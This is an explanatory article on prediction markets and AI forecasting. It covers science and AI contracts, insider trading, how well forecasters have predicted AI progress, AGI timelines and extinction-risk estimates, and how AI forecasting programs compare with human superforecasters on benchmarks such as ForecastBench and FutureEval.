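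The hantavirus contract on Polymarket was much bigger. When news broke in May 2026 of an outbreak on a cruise ship, traders put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic that year at 19%. By 1 June this had fallen to 5%. Scientific American compared prices on this and other contracts with the views of specialists. The contract's $14 million of trading is a large sum for a scientific question, but by November Kalshi was handling that much every five or six minutes, counted at face value.

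| Event | Market price, 1 June 2026 | Specialist's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 is the hottest year on record | 34% (Polymarket), 32% (Kalshi) | 28% |
| 2026 is the second hottest | 60% (Polymarket) | 67% |
| WHO declares a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 | 5% (Polymarket) | "Very, very low" |
| A quantum computer breaks a Bitcoin key by the end of 2026 | 3% (Polymarket) | Timescale probably too optimistic |
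| The same, by the end of 2027 | 16% (Polymarket) | Timescale probably too optimistic |

The temperature prices came close to the estimates of the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who updates his projections as new data arrive. This is encouraging, but traders could have read such projections for free. Someone who fully trusted his 28% estimate for a record could have bet against one at 66 cents and expected to make 9% in seven months, before fees. The gap may have remained because the possible profit was too small, or because traders had reasons to disagree with him.

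The 5% hantavirus price was probably too high, although it is not far from "very, very low". At 4% interest a year, lost interest alone could keep the price of an impossible event at about 2 cents until the end of December. Le's average correction for prices more than a month ahead would reduce 5% to about 2%. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage told Scientific American that people can learn something from such bets about how the public feels. If people trade because they are afraid, high trading volume is not a sign that they know much about viruses.

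The interest that traders forgo on their money could also explain most of the 3-cent price of a contract on a quantum computer breaking a Bitcoin key in 2026, but only about 6 cents of the 16-cent price of the 2027 contract. Specialists can't say for certain that a 16% chance is wrong. The cryptographer Chloe Martindale said that the necessary breakthrough could come this year or in 30 years.

News coverage helped create most of these markets. Schwarz argues that a story must already be big news before enough people trade on it, and he found no news report that began with a prediction market's price. Exchanges can therefore help people follow scientific stories that are already famous, but they are unlikely to alert anyone to lesser-known ones.

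### Contracts on AI

AI is constantly in the news and new models appear every few weeks, so it suits gamblers better than most technical subjects. Schwarz found a few dozen AI markets with $25 million of total trading, mainly on which company would have the best model on a given date. This was about 0.4% of the trading on the markets he judged useful.

Kalshi's weekly "best AI" contracts pay out according to Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Schwarz says that AI experts do not consider the ranking a credible measure of quality, and that a week is too short for the answer to affect anyone's decisions. Traders can also influence the result by voting, since a few votes might change a close ranking.

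Another Kalshi contract pays if a company's model has the top coding average on the website LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. LiveBench rewrites its test questions regularly so that models can't memorise the answers. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 83.94, according to Sun Media's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

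Kalshi's traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents. A panel of eight experts gave it a 35% chance and put OpenAI slightly ahead at 36.7%, mainly because they thought OpenAI might release a specialised coding model before the deadline. Sun Media does not name the panellists, so it is hard to say whose judgement deserves more weight. The traders may have focused too much on the current leader, or the panel may have overestimated the chance of a new release.

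The contract's wording makes the prices harder to interpret. Kalshi offered contracts on nine companies, and if any other company wins, all nine pay nothing. In August a model from Abacus.AI, which had no contract, was in fifth place. The panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If that was right, the nine prices should have added up to 90.5 cents, and anyone who scaled them up to total 100% would have overestimated every listed company's chance.

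Some contracts that the exchanges file under AI are really about business. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted $319,365, split among seven valuation ranges. For the range of $2.00 to $2.25 trillion, a buyer would pay 11.1 cents and a seller would get 3.2 cents. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 7%, but the offers were consistent with any probability between 3.2% and 11.1%.

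A government or charity worried about AI would learn little from these contracts, which cover rankings and valuations but not whether a safety method works or how soon AI could automate research. Exchanges choose questions that bettors will trade on, and a leaderboard regularly provides new dates and winners.

### Trading by insiders

Some employees already know the answers to many questions about AI companies. A few dozen people may know a model's release date or test scores weeks before the public does. Schwarz reports that OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets. He argues that many prices which seem to contain new information only reflect what insiders knew.

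The Nobel Peace Prize is a clearer example of a possible leak. In October 2025, bets on the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado surged hours before the committee named her the winner, and Norwegian officials investigated. If somebody leaked the name, the leak made the market more accurate but gave the public only a few hours' notice of the result.

Hanson's original proposal relied on people with private knowledge. In his neutrino story, the laboratory profits by trading on its own unpublished experiment, and those profits pay for the research. An employee who bets on a release date, by contrast, has not discovered anything, and the information belongs to the employer. The case for tolerating insider trading is stronger when a company is hiding something that outsiders need to know, such as a dangerous fault in a product.

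Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else, as Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985. Suppose a contract on whether a laboratory will release a model by Friday has an even chance of paying $1. A share *m* of orders comes from employees who know the answer, and everyone else buys or sells at random. When somebody buys, the chance of a payout rises to (1 + *m*)/2, so a market maker must charge that much to break even. For the same reason, the market maker can offer sellers only (1 − *m*)/2.

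If 10% of orders come from insiders, the market maker sells at 55 cents and buys at 45. If 30% do, the prices are 65 and 35. An outsider whose research puts the chance at 60% would buy at 55 cents but not at 65. The insiders' trades still move the price towards the truth, but the market no longer rewards outsiders for research, and rewarding research was the purpose of Hanson's scheme. People who see the price jump also can't tell whether an employee or a gambler caused it.

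Some employees can change the outcome as well as predict it. A manager who has bet against a release by Friday could find a reason to delay it until Monday. A contract on a laboratory's own decisions therefore gives its staff a small incentive to make worse ones, and the incentive grows with the amount they can win.

Whitaker and Mazlish wrote in 2024 that insider trading was not prohibited in prediction markets. Regulators have since become stricter. Mayer Brown reports that the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory in February 2026, after an exchange had closed two cases in which it accused members of trading on confidential information. According to Gayed, a rule that the CFTC adopted on 23 November gives exchanges 12 months to start filing daily records of each trader's name, employer and occupation.

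With those records, investigators could check whether any of a laboratory's employees traded just before a release. They would still miss an employee who tipped off a friend instead of trading. Polymarket's international exchange lets people trade through pseudonymous digital wallets, so there may be no record of a trader's employer.

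## How forecasts about AI have turned out

AI contracts on the exchanges are mostly about which company has the best model or what a company is worth. Most forecasts on other AI questions come from people a sponsor has paid, invited or surveyed. These forecasters have answered hundreds of questions since 2019, and enough of the questions have resolved to compare some answers with what happened.

### Test scores

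In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Forecasters on Hypermind predicted the best score that any model would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that they did poorly in the first year and underestimated progress. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that goes up to postgraduate level, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, the best score was 50.3%, which they had considered extremely unlikely. The results on an image test and a video test surprised them less.

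Hypermind's software may have contributed to the forecasting errors. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster complained that it limited how wide a range people could enter. The forecaster thought there was a 40% chance that their 90% range would have included the MMLU result if the software had allowed wider ranges, but that the MATH result would very probably have surprised them anyway.

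A larger group made the same mistake in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. The rules rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Of the 172 questions, 38 have resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four results in AI.

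| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, people who followed AI closely expected rapid progress, and their forecasts were much more accurate. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes most of them as fairly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI that could outperform human workers at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human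 extinction. Because the respondents were self-selected, their accuracy may be a poor guide to how well AI researchers in general forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute has recruited a broader group for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since mid-2025, it has asked the same people new questions each month. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The last row of the table gives the experts' forecast, and the other rows come from AI Digest's survey.

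| Forecast | Made | Forecasters | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1), end of 2025 | Around the start of 2025 | 380 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software, end of 2025 | Same | 378 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests, end of 2025 | Same | 345 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks, end of 2025 | Same | 352 | 60% | 72.6% |
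| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | Same | 353 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Same | 317 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | Same | 317 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

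The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

The last row measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The increase was most of what the experts had expected by the end of December, and the new result exceeded the public's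 median forecast of 3 hours.

### Revenue, public concern and harm

Forecasts about AI's effects outside the laboratory have been both too low and too high. AI Digest's respondents expected the three companies' revenue to reach about half of what it did. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. The same respondents expected public concern about technology to rise to more than three times its actual level.

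Revenue is the closest measure of adoption among these resolved questions. Customers spent much more on AI than forecasters expected, but this doesn't show whether the tools made them more productive.

Questions about harm are harder to find. AI Digest's survey had four questions about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models could be, but none of them asked whether anybody would be hurt. The median respondent put the chance that the rating would rise during 2025 at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. The fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. The ratings describe what OpenAI thinks its models could do, and some respondents expected the company to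 avoid reporting increases.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did better on benchmarks partly because they had more data to extrapolate. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes a similar divide in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents that write notes to themselves. He also expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, but neither happened as he described. In a later scenario, *AI 2027*, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the real laboratories still compete. These scenarios can't be scored like probabilities, and the comparison depends on which claims are counted.

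### Do the errors run one way?

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them. Their other errors have no consistent direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed a prize contest that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. The forecasts had no overall bias because the errors offset each other. Forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, and computing power and the number of research papers to rise more quickly. Prieto doubts that much can be learned about AI from some of these figures. The list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, for example, consists mostly of machines that run scientific simulations.

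The contest's forecasts were only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Each question had 25 to 100 forecasters, and accuracy did not improve with the number. An AI forecast from 25 people may therefore be about as good as one from 100, though the contest did not test groups as small as five. Metaculus reported better results on 64 of its yes-or-no AI questions. The median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, and a formula that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182.

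An earlier check, Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), found a slight lean in the opposite direction. It covered 41 questions on whether some development would happen by a given date, usually within a few months. The forecasts implied that 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. Sometimes a benchmark score failed to rise because nobody had tried to improve it.

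Questions about *when* something will happen can make good forecasters look too pessimistic. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 inventions a 10% chance of arriving within two years. After two years, about ten have arrived, all earlier than the forecasters thought likely, and the other 90 or so questions are still open. Anyone who grades only the resolved questions will conclude that the forecasters underestimated progress, even though their 10% estimate was accurate.

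Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect in Metaculus's data. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved events had resolved before their scheduled date. Including those 35 made events seem to happen 1.47 percentage points more often for a given forecast. Dillon had run into the same problem. Six of the seven resolved questions about dates had resolved earlier than forecasters expected, but another 34 were still open. Forecasters had given 11 events at least a 25% chance of having happened by then. Four of them had happened, while the forecasts implied at least five or six.

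The XPT's Mathematical Olympiad question has this bias, because it asked when AI would win gold and would still be open if AI had not won. Superforecasters gave the other three AI results an average probability of 12%, and experts gave them 30%, so the underestimate does not depend on the Olympiad question.

LEAP's question on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, can mislead people in the same way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040. An early success doesn't prove that this forecast was too low, because it covers about fifteen years. For such forecasts, Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk, in which case a 60% chance by the end of 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year. Lehmann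 prefers to ask for a probability for each year, which would have made the assumption unnecessary.

### Related questions

A single advance can settle many AI questions at once. OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores on both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, the latter from 55% to 71.7%. Someone who had not foreseen o3 would have been wrong about both for the same reason. Forecast errors can also share a cause outside AI. Dillon mentions that bitcoin mining caused a spike in graphics chip prices, which threw off one hardware forecast. The spike could have affected any other question that depended on those prices.

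Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap matters. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty questions are worth about seven independent ones. With 0.3 they are worth three, and with 0.5 fewer than two. More questions of the same sort hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand are worth no more than 3.3.

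Dillon calculated that if the 41 questions had been independent, unbiased forecasts would have produced 11 or fewer successes only 2.5% of the time. He warned that the questions were probably related and called the evidence weak. With an average correlation of just 0.1 between outcomes, the chance would be roughly one in six, too high for the shortfall to suggest bias.

The XPT results favour the experts' view of AI much more strongly if the questions are independent. The experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions are independent, these ratios can be multiplied, and the results favour the experts' view by 65 to 1. But all four results may reflect one development, that language models improved faster than most people expected. In that case the evidence is worth little more than one of the ratios, between 2 and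 4 to 1.

Published checks of forecasts can overlap too. Dillon, Prieto and Metaculus all used Metaculus's AI questions, including some of the same ones. In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, Hobbhahn (2022) found decent accuracy on 22 Metaculus questions, in the same four categories that Prieto later used. Counting these as four separate confirmations would overstate the evidence.

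### Experts and superforecasters

Experts in the XPT did better than superforecasters on AI, but that may not be because they understood it better. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than superforecasters, but they were less accurate. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and the AI experts were more accurate because AI did progress fast.

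Across the resolved questions on all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did not beat a simple program that assumed past trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median beat the program. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such a program.

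Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. LEAP asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. On some questions, superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group and now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

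### Dates for general AI

Most people who ask for an AI forecast want to know when AI will match humans at nearly everything. The answers vary by decades, depending on who is asked and how.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, survey published in 2018 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2061 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
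| AI Digest's respondents, around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2030 |
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people, 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
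| Metaculus, about 1,900 people, 2026 | First general AI | November 2030 |

Forecasts in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues depended heavily on how the question was worded. The median date for automating all occupations was 69 years later than the median date for machines outperforming people at every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps people asked about occupations imagine surgeons and judges, while people asked about tasks imagine something narrower. A reader who sees only one of these dates will get a misleading impression of what researchers believe.

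*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers moved their forecast from 2061 to 2047 because of real progress. Forecasters have long tended to predict general AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and 2047 was 24 years away when the researchers answered.

LEAP's median date of 2050 applies only if general AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians came from separate questions. The question also asks panellists to predict what the panel will later agree on, which can differ from what they believe themselves. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error involving another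 question of this kind, and the institute revised its report.

Estimates of how soon superintelligence will follow have changed even more. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 of four groups of experts, who expected superintelligence less than 30 years after AI reached human level. On Metaculus, the median forecast from 357 people is now that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after the first weakly general AI. Both forecasts remain untested, as do all the dates in the table.

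### Extinction and short-term skill

People can forecast results on existing AI benchmarks a year ahead with some skill. Respondents to AI Digest's survey could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. Five related benchmarks over a single year are a small sample, but they are better evidence than exists for any forecast of catastrophe.

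Superforecasters in the XPT put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", even though participants had spent months exchanging arguments and were rewarded for persuading each other. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

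Past accuracy doesn't show which group to believe. In the XPT, people with better scores on the resolved questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Both studies had so few independent questions that either could have missed a modest link between skill and belief. Even a strong link wouldn't be enough to show which group to believe, because someone who is good at extending a trend in test scores can still be bad at judging whether a very capable AI would turn on people.

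Waiting a few years won't settle the disagreement either. If a 20% risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over 75 years, the chance of getting through any three years without one is about 99%. If the risk is 0.12%, that chance is almost exactly 100%. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1% more likely if the sceptics are right, and the difference is smaller if the danger grows as AI becomes more capable.

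Researchers can check small probabilities for ordinary events by collecting many such events and counting how many happen. *The knowability of the future* does this with about a million resolved contracts and finds that events happen about as often as their prices imply. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is only one human species to observe. To tell whether 3% or 0.38% is the better forecast, researchers would want at least 100 separate risks of the same size, of which about three would happen if 3% was right and probably none if 0.38% was.

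Scoring can push forecasts of human extinction down. On Metaculus, 168 people have estimated the chance that humans will be extinct five years after general AI arrives, and the median is 1%. Nobody will be left to award points if humans are extinct, so a forecaster who cares only about points should say 0%, whatever they believe.

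## AI systems as forecasters and traders

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used a forecasting program from FutureSearch, Schwarz's company, to assess whether a new philanthropic project could help halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the program estimated 7% in five minutes, for $8, and cited 212 sources. A program from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

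Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, and it may be impossible even then because the United States does not routinely count colds. All three may agree because they drew on the same published evidence. But science markets have stayed small partly because few people will research an obscure question for a few dollars, and a program can do it at that price.

### How a forecasting program works

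Most forecasting programs combine a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, with software that takes it through a fixed series of steps. Developers call this software a scaffold.

1. **Search.** The program breaks the question into smaller ones, looks for news on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, supplied 30 short article summaries per question, from as far back as 60 days before it opened.
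2. **Draft.** The model receives the question, the resolution criteria and the news. Metaculus uses a standard prompt that asks for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer before it asks for a probability.
3. **Combine.** The program repeats the prompt, five times in both Lu's and Metaculus's tests, or sends it to several different models. It then takes the median or average. In a system built by the company Cassi, another model reads all the reasoning and produces the final forecast.
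4. **Adjust.** The developer can push the result away from 50%, as the Good Judgment Project did, or set limits on it. Limits are useful under a logarithmic score. With a scale of 100, a forecast of 0.1% scores only about 2 points better than one of 2% if the event does not happen, but 300 points worse if it does.

The scaffold, meaning the software built around a model, has become more important. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus program using one prompt and OpenAI's o3 model finished second of 96. By spring 2026, the best program of this kind finished 18th of 173. Metaculus also found that giving a model more time to reason improved its score in all eight pairs it tested, while changing the search provider made no clear difference.

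### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and software generates the other half from published data such as share prices and economic statistics. Because the superforecasters and the newest AI systems answered different questions, the institute adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty.

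In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and gave November 2026 as the most likely date for closing it.

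In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the best of them, the test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. So AI has probably caught up on this benchmark, a few months before the central projection. In February, the median superforecaster on the institute's LEAP panel expected AI to beat their score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

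The human score is the weak part of the comparison. It comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their platform questions had resolved by August 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses two-year-old human forecasts rather than current ones. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute accepts that its own adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

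### FutureEval

Metaculus's FutureEval contests include a live human team. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later, a schedule few human volunteers could keep. Metaculus received forecasts from 173 programs, or bots, on 297 scored questions. Outside developers entered 111 of the bots and competed for $50,000, or about $170 per question. Replication markets spent similar amounts on traders' tokens.

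Ten of Metaculus's best human forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could discuss it among themselves. Metaculus compared them with a team of the ten best bots, which it chose by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not join the team through luck on the shared ones. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 · ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

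where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 is what the bots would get for saying 57% when the Pros said 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and is equivalent to forecasting 69.8% instead of 70%. Chance could easily produce a gap that small (*p* = 0.935), but a sample of about a hundred questions can't rule out a modest human lead. The spring confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, and its lower end is equivalent to the bots forecasting 67% when the Pros forecast 70%. In summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

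Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions. A bot came third in spring 2026. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a bot led the summer contest on 20 August and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

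Whether AI will clearly outperform human forecasters is disputed. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans on geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is due to chance that nobody can forecast. The results so far are consistent with that view, but also with AI improving steadily and only now passing the human level. Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be clear within two years.

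These contests cover many subjects, so a good overall score may hide weaker results in science. All twelve models Lu tested scored worse on science and technology than on politics. The science questions may have been harder, and newer models have since replaced those twelve. Still, a sponsor interested in science should ask for separate science scores.

### Leaked answers and copied prices

A program can appear to forecast well because it had access to the answer. A language model's training data may include reports of the event, so testers use events that happened after the training data ends. Search is harder to control. If a tester uses questions that have already resolved, the program must not find news from after the forecast date, and a filter by publication date can let through an old article that has since been updated.

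To check whether a date filter kept out later news, Lu collected news for 130 questions on the day they opened and used the filter to collect it afterwards for another 334. The models' scores on the two sets did not differ significantly, which suggests that the filter worked.

Small leaks of answers can matter when two forecasters' scores are close. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench eight months before the institute did. Its program scored 0.108 to the superforecasters' 0.111, but it was tested on rounds that had already resolved, and its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. Seeing the answers to about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce that lead. ForecastBench's regular rounds and FutureEval avoid the problem by using only questions about future events.

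Copying is a subtler problem. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, so a program can score well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score that such a program would get, using an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecasts on ForecastBench's platform questions, August 2026 | Index (higher is better) |
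|---|---|
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have been more accurate if they had copied the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly more accurate, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices. Vaticinus Research, a forecasting company, reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), and found that superforecasters added far more information than the models did.

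When a scientific question has no market, an AI system has no price to copy. The baseline models' result of 51.5 may understate how well AI can forecast such questions, because those models also lacked the search tools of a full forecasting program. FutureEval is a better guide because Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, though a bot could still look up a public market on a similar question.

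### Programs that trade

FutureSearch put AI traders into a play-money market in January 2024. Schwarz reports in Asterisk that they outperformed most human traders, even with models that now look primitive. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money market. He did not expect to repeat this, because the AI had already taken the easiest profits and similar bots had begun to compete for the rest. Companies whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, so stories like this are weak evidence of how AI traders do on average.

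On an exchange, a bot that keeps making money has probably improved prices, because it profits by buying contracts that are too cheap and selling ones that are too expensive. AI also makes it worthwhile to correct smaller pricing errors. Whitaker and Mazlish thought few people would read a physics paper for a $9 profit, but a program that does the research for $8 would come out slightly ahead. Its owner still gives up the interest the stake could have earned, so cheap research does little to correct prices on questions that take ten years to resolve.

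In a subsidised market, a bot can improve the price and still be a bad bargain for the sponsor. Suppose the sponsor runs an LMSR with a *b* of $10,400, and a bot moves the price from 50% to a correct 80%. The bot's owner can expect to earn about $2,000 from a forecast that cost $8. If the sponsor had first bought a similar forecast and opened the market at, say, 75%, moving the price to 80% would have earned about $73. The subsidy would then have paid mostly for what traders knew beyond that forecast.

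Testing whether bots improve prices requires similar markets with and without them. Chakravorti and colleagues ran such markets on whether studies would replicate. Adding bots may have made people's forecasts worse, but those bots were much simpler than today's AI traders.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand opinions

Since programs are cheap, a sponsor could fill a market with a thousand of them. The price would then appear to rest on a large crowd, but the formula for related questions also applies to related forecasters. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and any two have errors with a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

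σ² · (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Independent forecasters would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. For a thousand programs with a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative figure, that is

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 500.5 ≈ 2

If a thousand equally accurate forecasting programs have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts is about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Ten of these programs are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, so the other 990 add almost nothing. Three forecasters of the same accuracy, but with a correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to 2.1, slightly more than the thousand programs.

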